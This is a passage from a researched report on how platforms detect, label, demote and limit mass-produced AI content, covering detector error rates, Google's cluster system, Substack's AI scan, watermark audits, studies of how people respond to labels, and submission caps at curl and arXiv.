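| LinkedIn's reports and classifier | 40% fewer views of what it classes as slop | LinkedIn |
| Snapchat's exclusion of wholly AI-generated videos from Spotlight recommendations | None | No one |
| Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations | AI tracks at 1–3% of streams | Deezer |
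| Deezer's refusal to pay for fraudulent streams | Up to 85% of AI-track streams judged fraudulent | Deezer |
| YouTube's refusal to pay for repetitive channels | None | No one |
| Disappearance of YouTube slop channels | 16 of the 100 largest | Kapwing |
| Spotify's removal of spam | 75 million tracks removed | Spotify |

Only LinkedIn's figure compares the audience for slop before and after a change, and it covers a few weeks. Spotify and Kapwing counted removals, which measure effort more than results. DFRLab and Pangram provide independent evidence of how much AI content people publish or encounter, but neither tested a particular rule. Researchers tested Reddit's quarantines against a comparison group, but no outside study has yet done the same for these measures.

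### Platforms that promote AI tools

Most of these companies also encourage people to make AI content. Google, for example, owns YouTube and develops Veo, a video generator. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority while promising to support good AI content. Mohan also said that more than a million channels had used AI tools in December, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026).

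Google can also profit from slop outside YouTube. Weedon and colleagues cite the journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French. Their owners try to get stories into Google Discover, a personalised feed on Android phones and in Google's app, and some earn thousands of euros a day from Google's advertising service. One story that Discover promoted to millions of people claimed that French banknotes would cease to exist.

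Children's videos have drawn the sharpest criticism. Fortune (2026) covered a letter to Google and YouTube from about 200 organisations, and quoted a critic who objected to YouTube's investment in Animaj, a company that uses AI to make children's animation. YouTube replied that 15 channels criticised in earlier press coverage were not on YouTube Kids, its service for children, and that it had removed videos that broke its child-safety rules. This reply did not address the objection to the Animaj investment.

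For years, LinkedIn built AI writing tools into its service, which 404 Media notes made it easy to post AI-generated text. LinkedIn has now replaced the "enhance" button with a tool that only proofreads. Snap still recommends videos that people have edited or enhanced with its own AI tools, and marks them with an indicator.

The companies may still be sincere. YouTube has a commercial reason to act, because advertisers threatened in 2025 to withdraw money unless it dealt with slop, and LinkedIn gave up a feature it had heavily promoted. There are also good reasons to permit AI editing while discouraging fully automated videos. But a company that sells AI tools has an incentive to define slop in a way that excludes its own customers' work, and to set penalties that leave most of the views and advertising income intact.

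YouTube also decides what to measure. It could publish the number of channels it has stopped paying, the views they received in the following six months, and how many of their owners opened new channels. Weedon and colleagues list how slop producers respond to changes in platform rules as an open question, and say such research depends on data that platforms have become less willing to share. Meta, for example, closed CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders had used to track Facebook posts.

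## Finding mass producers without punishing legitimate creators

A platform that wants to demote mass-produced content or stop paying for it must first find the people who make it. Software can estimate whether AI made a single item, examine how an account publishes, or look for accounts that act together. Each method misses some mass producers and flags some people who have done nothing wrong.

### Items, accounts and networks

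Checking items individually works from a producer's first upload, but it only estimates how somebody made a text or video, while the harm comes from volume and carelessness. An AI detector may flag a well-researched essay that its author polished with AI, and it will miss a channel that films the same staged animal rescue every day.

Publishing habits are more direct evidence of mass production. An account that uploads from one template every 20 minutes, day and night, is probably automated, but so is a good weather service. A producer can also spread the work over ten accounts so that none of them looks busy. Account history can also mislead, because someone who buys a channel also gets its normal-looking past. Silverman (2025), in *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity*, describes a study that identified thousands of channels that had changed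 their name, description and subject, typically after a sale.

Network detection looks for signs that one person or program controls several accounts. It suits operations such as the fake war news that DFRLab traced to more than two dozen YouTube channels. It would probably miss the people who copied Adavia Davis's history documentaries, because they are not connected to one another. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2026) also warns that signals of coordination often have "recall gaps", partly because the videos in a network differ too much to count as duplicates. Network detection could also wrongly flag a company that dubs one show into ten languages and runs ten channels with the same templates, schedule and equipment.

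### How Google's cluster system works

Another Google team combined the three methods. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a system that works in five steps:

1. Group related accounts. Google's algorithms use technical signals, such as the timing of activity and patterns in how accounts use its programming interfaces, to find accounts that one person or script probably controls.
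2. Look for synthetic patterns. A classifier scores the accounts' content, using visual features and a numerical representation of the text's meaning that can match scripts even after rewording. Groups of related accounts with similar synthetic content go to the next step.
3. Summarize the evidence. A model condenses video frames, audio and transcripts into a short text, taking account of repeated storylines, how fast the channel uploads and how quickly it posted its first video.
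4. Judge the channel. A large language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the summary and estimates how likely the channel is to be synthetic spam.
5. Act or refer. The system penalizes channels with very high scores automatically, approves those that look legitimate, and sends ambiguous ones to human reviewers.

Spammers change their methods, so Mathur and colleagues adapt the language model in two ways. Low-rank adaptation trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Automatic prompt optimization changes the model's instructions, which is faster than retraining. The researchers acknowledge that they had few results for the newest video generators because they lacked enough labelled examples.

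The paper relies on the grouping step to protect individuals who are experimenting with AI. But the system mainly targets impersonation, gore and scams, much of which platforms already prohibit. The paper therefore offers more guidance on catching abusive networks than on handling content that is merely dull and repetitive.

In the two categories with results for automatic penalties, AI-narrated stories and sexual content, 95% of the model's automatic penalties were correct, so one in 20 was wrong unless a later safeguard caught it. The model caught 83% of the violations in AI-narrated stories and 68% in sexual content. In a third category, shocking content that raises child-safety concerns, only 72% of automatic approvals were correct.

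### Two versions of the abstract

Google researchers have published different abstracts under the paper's title. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) wrote the first, and Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) wrote a later one.

| | First abstract | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Deployed at a major Online Video Platform" | A framework "designed for online video platforms" |
| Main result | 50,000 clusters, with 130,000 channels, terminated in six months | Test on 16,250 weekly candidate channels in six categories of abuse |
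| False positive rate | Not given | Below 0.05% |
| Human work | About 83 review hours saved; human reviews cut by 50% | 74% of triage automated; over 1,100 review hours saved per week |

The later abstract doesn't repeat or withdraw the claim about 130,000 channels. The full paper by Mathur and colleagues, which has a third abstract, also gives no count, but it mentions a six-month baseline and reports that less than 1% of decisions were overturned.

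The platform is also unconfirmed. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) explains that a newsletter writer, Jim Louderback, linked the system to YouTube because Google employees wrote the paper and its signals fit the site. YouTube responded that academic research helps the industry understand the problem but does not reflect the layers of protection the company uses to enforce its policies, according to *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 130,000 channels are therefore not a confirmed count of YouTube's enforcement.

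The figures are also hard to reconcile. Terminating 130,000 channels in 26 weeks means 5,000 a week, and if one in 20 was a mistake, 250 a week would be wrong. At the false positive rate in the later abstract, at most eight would be. Human review or the grouping step may have removed most of the errors, or the two figures may come from tests that aren't comparable.

### Small error rates and large numbers

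The limit of eight comes from a simple multiplication:

16,250 candidates × 0.05% ≈ 8 wrongly flagged channels a week

The true number would be lower, because the rate applies only to the legitimate channels among the candidates. A small team could check eight channels in a morning.

Applying the same rate to every upload would be very different. The video generator Higgsfield AI alone produces 4.5 million videos a day, according to The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, so a large platform could plausibly receive tens of millions of uploads from all sources. Suppose it receives 20 million legitimate videos a day:

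20,000,000 × 0.05% = 10,000 wrongly flagged videos a day

This is probably too pessimistic, since an ordinary family video looks much less like spam than a channel already flagged as suspicious. But even a tenth of that rate would produce 1,000 mistakes a day.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common spam is. Suppose a detector finds 83% of spam and wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else. If 3,000 of 10,000 candidates are spam, it flags 2,490 correctly and about four by mistake. If only 1,000 of a million uploads are spam, it flags 830 correctly and about 500 by mistake, so 38% of its flags are wrong. A platform can lower that share by first narrowing the search to suspicious groups, as Google's system does.

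### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake text written without AI for AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, when almost none should have been AI-generated. Pangram flagged two of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593, about 8%. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts, although that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of around 1.5%.

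Text that people write and AI edits is much harder to classify usefully. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested both detectors on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of every abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited 2013–2015 abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

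The detectors correctly flagged text that AI had reworded. But a platform that treated a flag as proof of mass production would punish people who did the research and wrote the first version themselves. Gemini was instructed to rewrite the prose, so people who use AI only to correct grammar may be flagged less often.

Karr and colleagues also put the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine-written text. Each detector then missed at least 96% of them. Someone who openly uses AI to improve their English could therefore be more likely to get into trouble than someone who generates everything and hides it.

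Adding a "mixed" category does not solve this. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence results as AI use. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate categories for polishing sentences and reorganizing a text. These categories would be more informative than a percentage, but they still wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the facts.

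The evidence is mixed on whether AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native speakers. In a 2023 study summarized in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged many English-test essays by Chinese students but few texts by native speakers. The detection company Turnitin later reported a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper mentions only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

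Detectors also differ widely in how often they flag human writing as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT, and false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After human editors improved the English, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero. It also had no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not directly measure bias against non-native writers. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

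A platform should therefore test the exact detector it plans to use on its own users' writing, including edited and non-native work. It should also test the detector in languages other than English, where it may miss AI text. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine-written text in a non-English test, so a platform relying on it might police English-language writers more strictly than others.

### The dispute over Substack's detector

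On July 21, 2026, the newsletter platform Substack introduced a button that scans posts with Pangram to estimate how much of the text came from AI (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*). The button works on texts of more than 100 words and shows the result only to the person who asked for it, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight 'Claudefishing'*. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argued that readers should know when they are giving their attention to something with no human thought behind it.

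Some writers objected to Substack's AI-detection tool because they use AI and see nothing wrong with it. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* quotes a post in which Mack Collier told readers that AI made his posts better structured. Others use no AI and feared false accusations. *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026) quotes Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, as saying the tool made writers "guilty until proven human". Readers pay Substack writers directly, so a wrong result could cost a writer income even if Substack imposed no penalty. But Sam Kriss, another Substack writer, welcomed the tool and thought it was "good enough".

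Pangram estimates its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, which matches the test on web pages. At that rate, a writer who publishes 100 posts a year would have about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Among 10,000 such writers, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 posts a year. These errors might fall repeatedly on the same writers, because a detector that misclassifies a writer's style once may do so again.

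Short passages are more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram rated about 300 words of an old essay as 100% AI-written. He says he wrote it without AI, and when he entered the whole essay, some 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) got ratings of 100% AI for two transcripts of human speech, but at 65 and 52 words, both were below Substack's minimum length. Anyone who wants to discredit a writer can paste selected passages into Pangram directly until one is rated as AI-written.

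Substack said the scans do not affect which posts people discover on the site. Writers can turn detection off for a post, report or remove a result they think is wrong, and publish a statement about how they work. Mass producers of slop can also turn detection off, so the tool is a poor way to catch them. It seems defensible as information for readers, but using the same score to cut a writer's audience or income would require much better safeguards.

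### Creators who do not show their faces

Many YouTube channels have never had a host on camera. They offer narrated explanations, ambient videos or educational material, and some of their creators want privacy. AI tools have made this format very easy to imitate, and The Next Web reports that YouTube's recommendations now favour videos with a visible person. Some creators have responded by hiring cheap presenters through freelance websites. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, said of people who make similar videos without showing their faces that "most of them are getting demonetised".

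These complaints are plausible, but they don't show how many channels YouTube has penalized by mistake. Channels without a host also face more competition from AI videos, which could reduce their views even if YouTube treated them as before. A fair test would compare channels with and without a host over the same period, using only channels that started before modern video generators and have never used AI.

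If YouTube does treat a missing face as a sign of AI, it is using a bad measure. It would penalize a teacher who records all the narration at home, and a mass producer could get around it by paying an actor or generating a realistic presenter. The Next Web reports that a pattern in the latest 30 uploads can end payments for every video on a channel, so one mistake could cost someone the income from years of work.

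In March 2026 YouTube began testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop. The ratings could help YouTube find videos that people dislike. They are weaker evidence of how a video was made, because viewers are poor at recognizing AI and may rate a video as slop when its human narrator has a flat voice.

### What a fair process needs

Any detector will catch some legitimate creators, so the process for correcting mistakes matters as much as the error rate. The platform should tell people when it penalizes their account, ideally before the penalty starts. Delay would be dangerous with an active scam, but the platform can usually give a channel of repetitive animal videos a week's notice.

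The notice should also give a reason that the owner can answer. "Our system rated this 92% AI" is not enough, because an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot point to a source that others can inspect. "These 12 channels published nearly the same script within an hour" is much better, because a dubbing company, for example, could reply that it owns all 12 and that each serves a different language. Platforms could also let such companies register their channels in advance, but registration should not exempt them from the rules.

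Someone who did not make the original decision should then look at evidence beyond the score. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. A video creator could provide recordings or editing files. These checks shouldn't require people to show their faces in public. The reviewer should accept several kinds of evidence, since not everyone keeps drafts.

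Platforms also need a deadline for deciding appeals, because a successful appeal can't restore the views, subscribers and recommendations that a channel lost while waiting. Two weeks would be reasonable for most cases. While the appeal is pending, the platform could hold the channel's advertising income and pay it out if the creator wins.

The workload looks manageable. Suppose a platform terminates 5,000 channels a week, one in ten owners appeals, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. According to the later Google abstract, automation saves more than 1,100 hours of review a week, so appeals would use less than a quarter of that time.

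Platforms offer some of these safeguards, but the public evidence is patchy:

| Safeguard | What platforms offer |
|---|---|
| Notice | LinkedIn tells authors when members report a post as slop; Facebook notified administrators of groups it penalized for false stories |
| A specific reason | Facebook's notices told administrators which kind of offence to correct; Substack's scan gives an estimate of AI use |
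| Human review | Google's system sends ambiguous cases to people, but very high scores bypass them; Substack accepts reports of wrong scans |
| A time limit | Neither Substack's statement to 404 Media nor Google's paper gives one |
| Reversal rates | Google's paper gives a rate below 1%, without the number of appeals |

YouTube's statement also mentions strong protections for legitimate creators who use AI, but 凤凰网's account gives no details. European Union law requires reasons for many such decisions.

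A low reversal rate can understate how often a platform penalizes accounts by mistake. Outlook Respawn calculates that 1% of Google's 50,000 clusters would be about 500, and points out that this leaves out creators who never appealed or whose appeals failed. Suppose a platform penalizes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. If only ten of those 100 owners appeal and eight succeed, the platform can report reversing just 0.8% of its decisions, although 10% were mistaken. To show its error rate fairly, it would have to publish the number of penalties, appeals and reversals, and have people recheck a random sample of the accounts whose owners did not appeal.

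## Labels, watermarks and user controls

A provenance signal is a watermark or metadata that an AI provider attaches to a file when its model generates the file. The signal removes much of the guesswork of relying on detectors, which are sometimes wrong about whether AI made something. A platform that finds the signal can label the post or let users filter it out.

### How a label reaches the viewer

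A label works only if the provider embeds a signal, the signal survives editing and uploading, the platform reads the signal and displays the label, and the viewer notices it.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA metadata records where a file came from, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. But the signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record. A screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and many programs drop it when they compress or convert a file.

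Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the content itself. The generator slightly changes pixels or sounds in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can recognise. Such a watermark usually survives a screenshot or compression, though heavy editing or a deliberate attack can destroy it. Somebody who runs an open model on their own computer can often avoid adding a label or watermark.

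### What platforms label

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular AI tools on September 21, 2026 for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street. Of the 17 files they got, 15 carried machine-readable signals. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark. The researchers posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads.

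After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of them (61%). Leaving out Luma's files raises the rate only to 34 of 52 (65%), so most of the failures happened even though the file carried a signal when the tool produced it. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files, which carried that metadata. X missed everything from Adobe and from the video editor CapCut. YouTube labelled Luma's video and Instagram labelled Luma's image, so both platforms seem to use other methods too.

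The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. Those that remained were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own metadata to posts it had labelled. When someone downloads an AI video from Instagram and reposts it elsewhere, the next platform will therefore often have fewer signals that it is AI-generated.

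Earlier audits had worse results. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). For a second audit in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in the September 2026 test |
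|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, but the two audits used different files. Some of Indicator's came from Meta's generator, which did not appear to add C2PA metadata at the time, while the September test included only one file from Meta. Results for particular tools also vary. YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, but missed the only one it received in September.

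Posts that people encounter are a harder test than untouched files from a new account. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "war" and "migrants". They identified 43 as deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

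Viewers can also overlook a correct label. About 60% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram were visible without opening the post's description. If Instagram labels 82% of AI uploads and shows 60% of those labels directly, someone scrolling past would see a label on about half of those uploads (0.82 × 0.60 = 49%). Many of the 18 focus group participants in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

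### Disclosure rules and wrong labels

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen had rules or practices for disclosing or labelling AI content, and 13 said they added labels automatically.

Six platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, focused their disclosure rules on realistic content. YouTube exempted animation and the use of AI for "production assistance". A channel could therefore publish 500 repetitive cartoons for children without disclosing that AI made them. The scripts that Adavia Davis gets from Claude would probably count as production assistance, but his AI-generated visuals might need a label if they looked realistic.

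Only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal a label that wrongly marked someone's work as AI-generated. TikTok told creators that they could not remove an automatic label. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube has since started to let creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

Wrong AI labels can hurt people who have built a reputation on avoiding AI. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that an AI badge can feel like a "scarlet letter" to them. A label can also mislead even when the signal behind it is accurate. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a blemish, viewers may conclude that the whole picture is fake. More platforms should offer appeals, and their labels should distinguish editing from full generation.

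### How people respond to labels

Even a perfect labelling system would achieve little if people ignored the labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human expert had, and gave a third no information about the author.

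Of the people told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed the label, but it made almost no difference to how much the message persuaded them. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label might have reduced the messages' effect by up to about 18%, but a larger reduction is unlikely. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

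Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find a small loss of trust. They gave 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it. The wording of the labels may explain part of the difference between this study and that of Gallegos and colleagues, who described their AI as an expert.

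Labels seem to have more effect on how people treat creators. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), in *Made with AI*, combined TikTok data with eight experiments and found that disclosing AI use reduced engagement. People felt less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the post had taken less effort. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a marketing newsletter's summary, says the TikTok data covered 1.1 million posts and disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8%. The effect disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take effort to use.

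Two smaller experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, had similar results. Copenhagen Business School reports that engagement fell substantially for posts labelled as fully AI-generated and less for those labelled as AI-enhanced. But *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found no effect on how likely people said they were to engage. This may be because people feel little connection to whoever posts a political image, so a label does less to weaken it.

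A loss of 7 or 8% would matter little to most mass producers. Inception Point's average podcast episode, for example, could still make a profit after losing far more of its audience. A creator who depends on a close relationship with regular viewers might lose a larger share than 7 or 8%.

Disclosure probably harms careful creators more than careless ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was mandatory. This gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use, yet roughly 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok are applied by creators themselves.

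### Do labels make unlabelled fakes more credible?

When a platform labels only some AI images, people may conclude that an image without a label is real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found in two experiments with 11,044 people that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

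Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, measured how much labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. They showed 877 Germans 12 Instagram-style posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six images. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.057. Among the unlabelled images, the gain was clear only for real photographs, where it is harmless. For AI images it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

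In a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Labels raised the share who recognised false claims shown with AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with real photographs, such as an old picture with a misleading new caption.

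One group in this survey saw labels from a faulty system that missed a third of the AI images. People in this group were more likely to believe false claims with AI images than people who saw complete labelling. The researchers did not separately report how the faulty system compared with having no labels, so this result doesn't show that faulty labelling is worse than none.

*It Works When It Works* suggests why the results are mixed. After people saw labelled images, unlabelled AI images seemed more authentic to them by contrast, but they also became more suspicious in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The danger that labels will make unlabelled AI fakes more convincing therefore looks small on current evidence. There is stronger evidence for the danger from real photographs with false captions, though it comes mainly from one experiment.

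### Filters and sliders

People still have to scroll past labeled content they don't want, but filters can keep it out of their feeds. In October 2025 Pinterest introduced a setting that lets people see fewer AI-generated images in categories such as beauty, art and home decor. The following month TikTok announced a slider that lets people request more or less AI-generated content. Neither company promises that its control will remove all such content. AI Directory, summarizing an article in The Verge, reports that people still can't easily filter AI posts out of YouTube, Instagram or TikTok.

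Neither Pinterest nor TikTok appears to have published how many people use its control or how much less AI content they then see.

A filter can hide only the videos that the platform recognises as AI-generated. Suppose 21 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated, as in Kapwing's test of YouTube Shorts. If the platform recognised 61% of them, the overall rate in the September upload test, a filter would hide 13 and leave eight among the remaining 87 videos (9%). If the platform recognised 33%, the rate for deepfakes, the filter would hide seven and leave 14 among the remaining 93 (15%).

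Even an imperfect filter would help people whose "not interested" clicks have made little difference. It would also let people who enjoy AI cat videos keep watching them, so the platform would not have to decide whose taste is right.

Filters would do less to discourage producers. If one viewer in ten turned on a perfect filter, and these viewers had watched as much AI content as everyone else, producers would lose 10% of their views. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people who dislike AI content enough to change a setting may already avoid it.

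### Origin and volume

A label shows where an item came from but doesn't address the volume of items, which causes much of the harm. A volunteer who receives 200 mistaken bug reports gains little from learning that AI wrote them, because someone still has to check each one. Labels, like AI detectors, also don't distinguish careful work from careless work.

Provenance signals could be more useful to platforms than to viewers. A platform that reads them can count how many AI-generated videos each account posts, which is better evidence of mass production than any single label. Andy Parsons, a director at Adobe who helps to lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. But producers can remove the metadata by screen-recording the video, and they have more reason to do so if the platform penalizes files that carry it.

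Labels for whole accounts address the problem more directly. Instagram has introduced an optional "AI creator" label that people can add to their profiles. A platform could also display how many videos an account posted in the past month, which would require no judgement about quality or AI use. Viewers could then recognise many mass producers, although a producer could spread the videos over several accounts. None of these experiments tested a label of this kind.

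### Certifying work made by people

Platforms could instead label work that people made without AI. YouTube already adds a "Captured with a camera" note to a video's description when C2PA metadata confirms it. This approach creates better incentives, because a photographer wants to keep such a label, whereas a producer of slop would often prefer to remove an AI label.

A "human-made" label might also reduce the side effects of partial labelling. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a 2020 study of misinformation warnings in which "verified" labels on some headlines prevented unlabelled headlines from gaining credibility. They suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way.

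Such certificates have serious limits. A camera record shows that a device captured a scene, but somebody may have staged the scene or filmed a screen. Essays and drawings have no camera record. If certificates became common, people might come under suspicion because their devices can't produce the metadata or because a platform had stripped it.

Some companies simply promise that people made their work. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* describes a LEGO campaign for the World Cup with the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI. A well-known brand risks embarrassment if such a promise is false, but an anonymous account can use the same hashtag and lose nothing. Even a reliable certificate of human authorship would do little to limit the volume of content, since a channel that filmed the same animal rescue 100 times could earn one for every video.

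## Limits on submission where people must review everything

A magazine editor has to read at least part of a story before rejecting it, whereas nobody at Deezer has to listen to its AI-generated tracks, most of which get hardly any plays. Research archives, encyclopedias, software projects and moderated forums have the same problem as magazines. Reviewers have already spent time on a bad submission by the time it is hidden from the public, so these places have tried to limit what people send.

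AI has made submissions much cheaper to produce but not much cheaper to check. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the data-transfer tool curl, quoted an example from Contrast Security in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to sort them, which Contrast priced at $128,000. The half hour is an assumption by Contrast, which sells security software, but even at five minutes per finding, checking would cost about $21,000, or 68 times as much as the scan.

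### How a queue grows

In September 2025, curl had seven people assessing security reports and received three or four a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Each report took between a few hours and several days, and usually occupied several of the seven. Suppose that a report takes eight hours of work in total, and that each reviewer can spare five hours a week. The team can then finish 35 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.4 reports a week, and:

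weekly growth of the backlog = reports received − reports finished

| Reports per week | Hours of work needed | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new report by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 28 | None | Days |
| 5 | 40 | About 33 | 7 weeks |
| 7 | 56 | About 137 | 31 weeks |
| 14 | 112 | About 500 | More than 2 years |

The team can handle 25% more reports. If reports double, the wait rises from days to seven months and keeps growing. A report of a serious flaw then waits as long as a worthless one unless someone looks at both.

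Reviewers often prevent the backlog by giving up other things. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time in his life.

### Six places and their remedies

Six cases cover most of the remedies people have tried: Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine; arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review; Amazon's self-publishing service; the English Wikipedia; curl; and Reddit's volunteer-run forums, called subreddits.

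| Kind of limit | Examples | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Amazon: three new titles a day (September 2023); arXiv: two papers a month (October 2026); curl: two open code changes per contributor (October 2026) | arXiv's submissions rose again in the first month |
| Fee or deposit | None of the six charges one; curl stopped paying for reports (February 2026) | curl received more reports, of better quality |
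| Reputation check | arXiv: peer review first for some computer science papers (October 2025); endorsement for new authors (January 2026) | No separate figures |
| Disclosure | curl: reporters declare AI use | Reporters soon stopped admitting it |
| Ban | Individual subreddits; Wikipedia (August 2025 and March 2026); arXiv: one-year suspensions (May 2026) | Little measurement |
| Closure | Clarkesworld (February 2023); curl (July 2026) | Both reopened within five weeks |

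### Caps on each sender

Amazon's cap would let one account publish 1,095 books a year, so it restrains only extreme automation. When Amazon introduced the cap, it said that it had seen no spike in new titles and that the cap would affect very few publishers.

arXiv's cap is much tighter. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since October 1, each person has been able to submit two papers a month and have three active at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers, and that other people's papers could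 wait days or weeks as a result.

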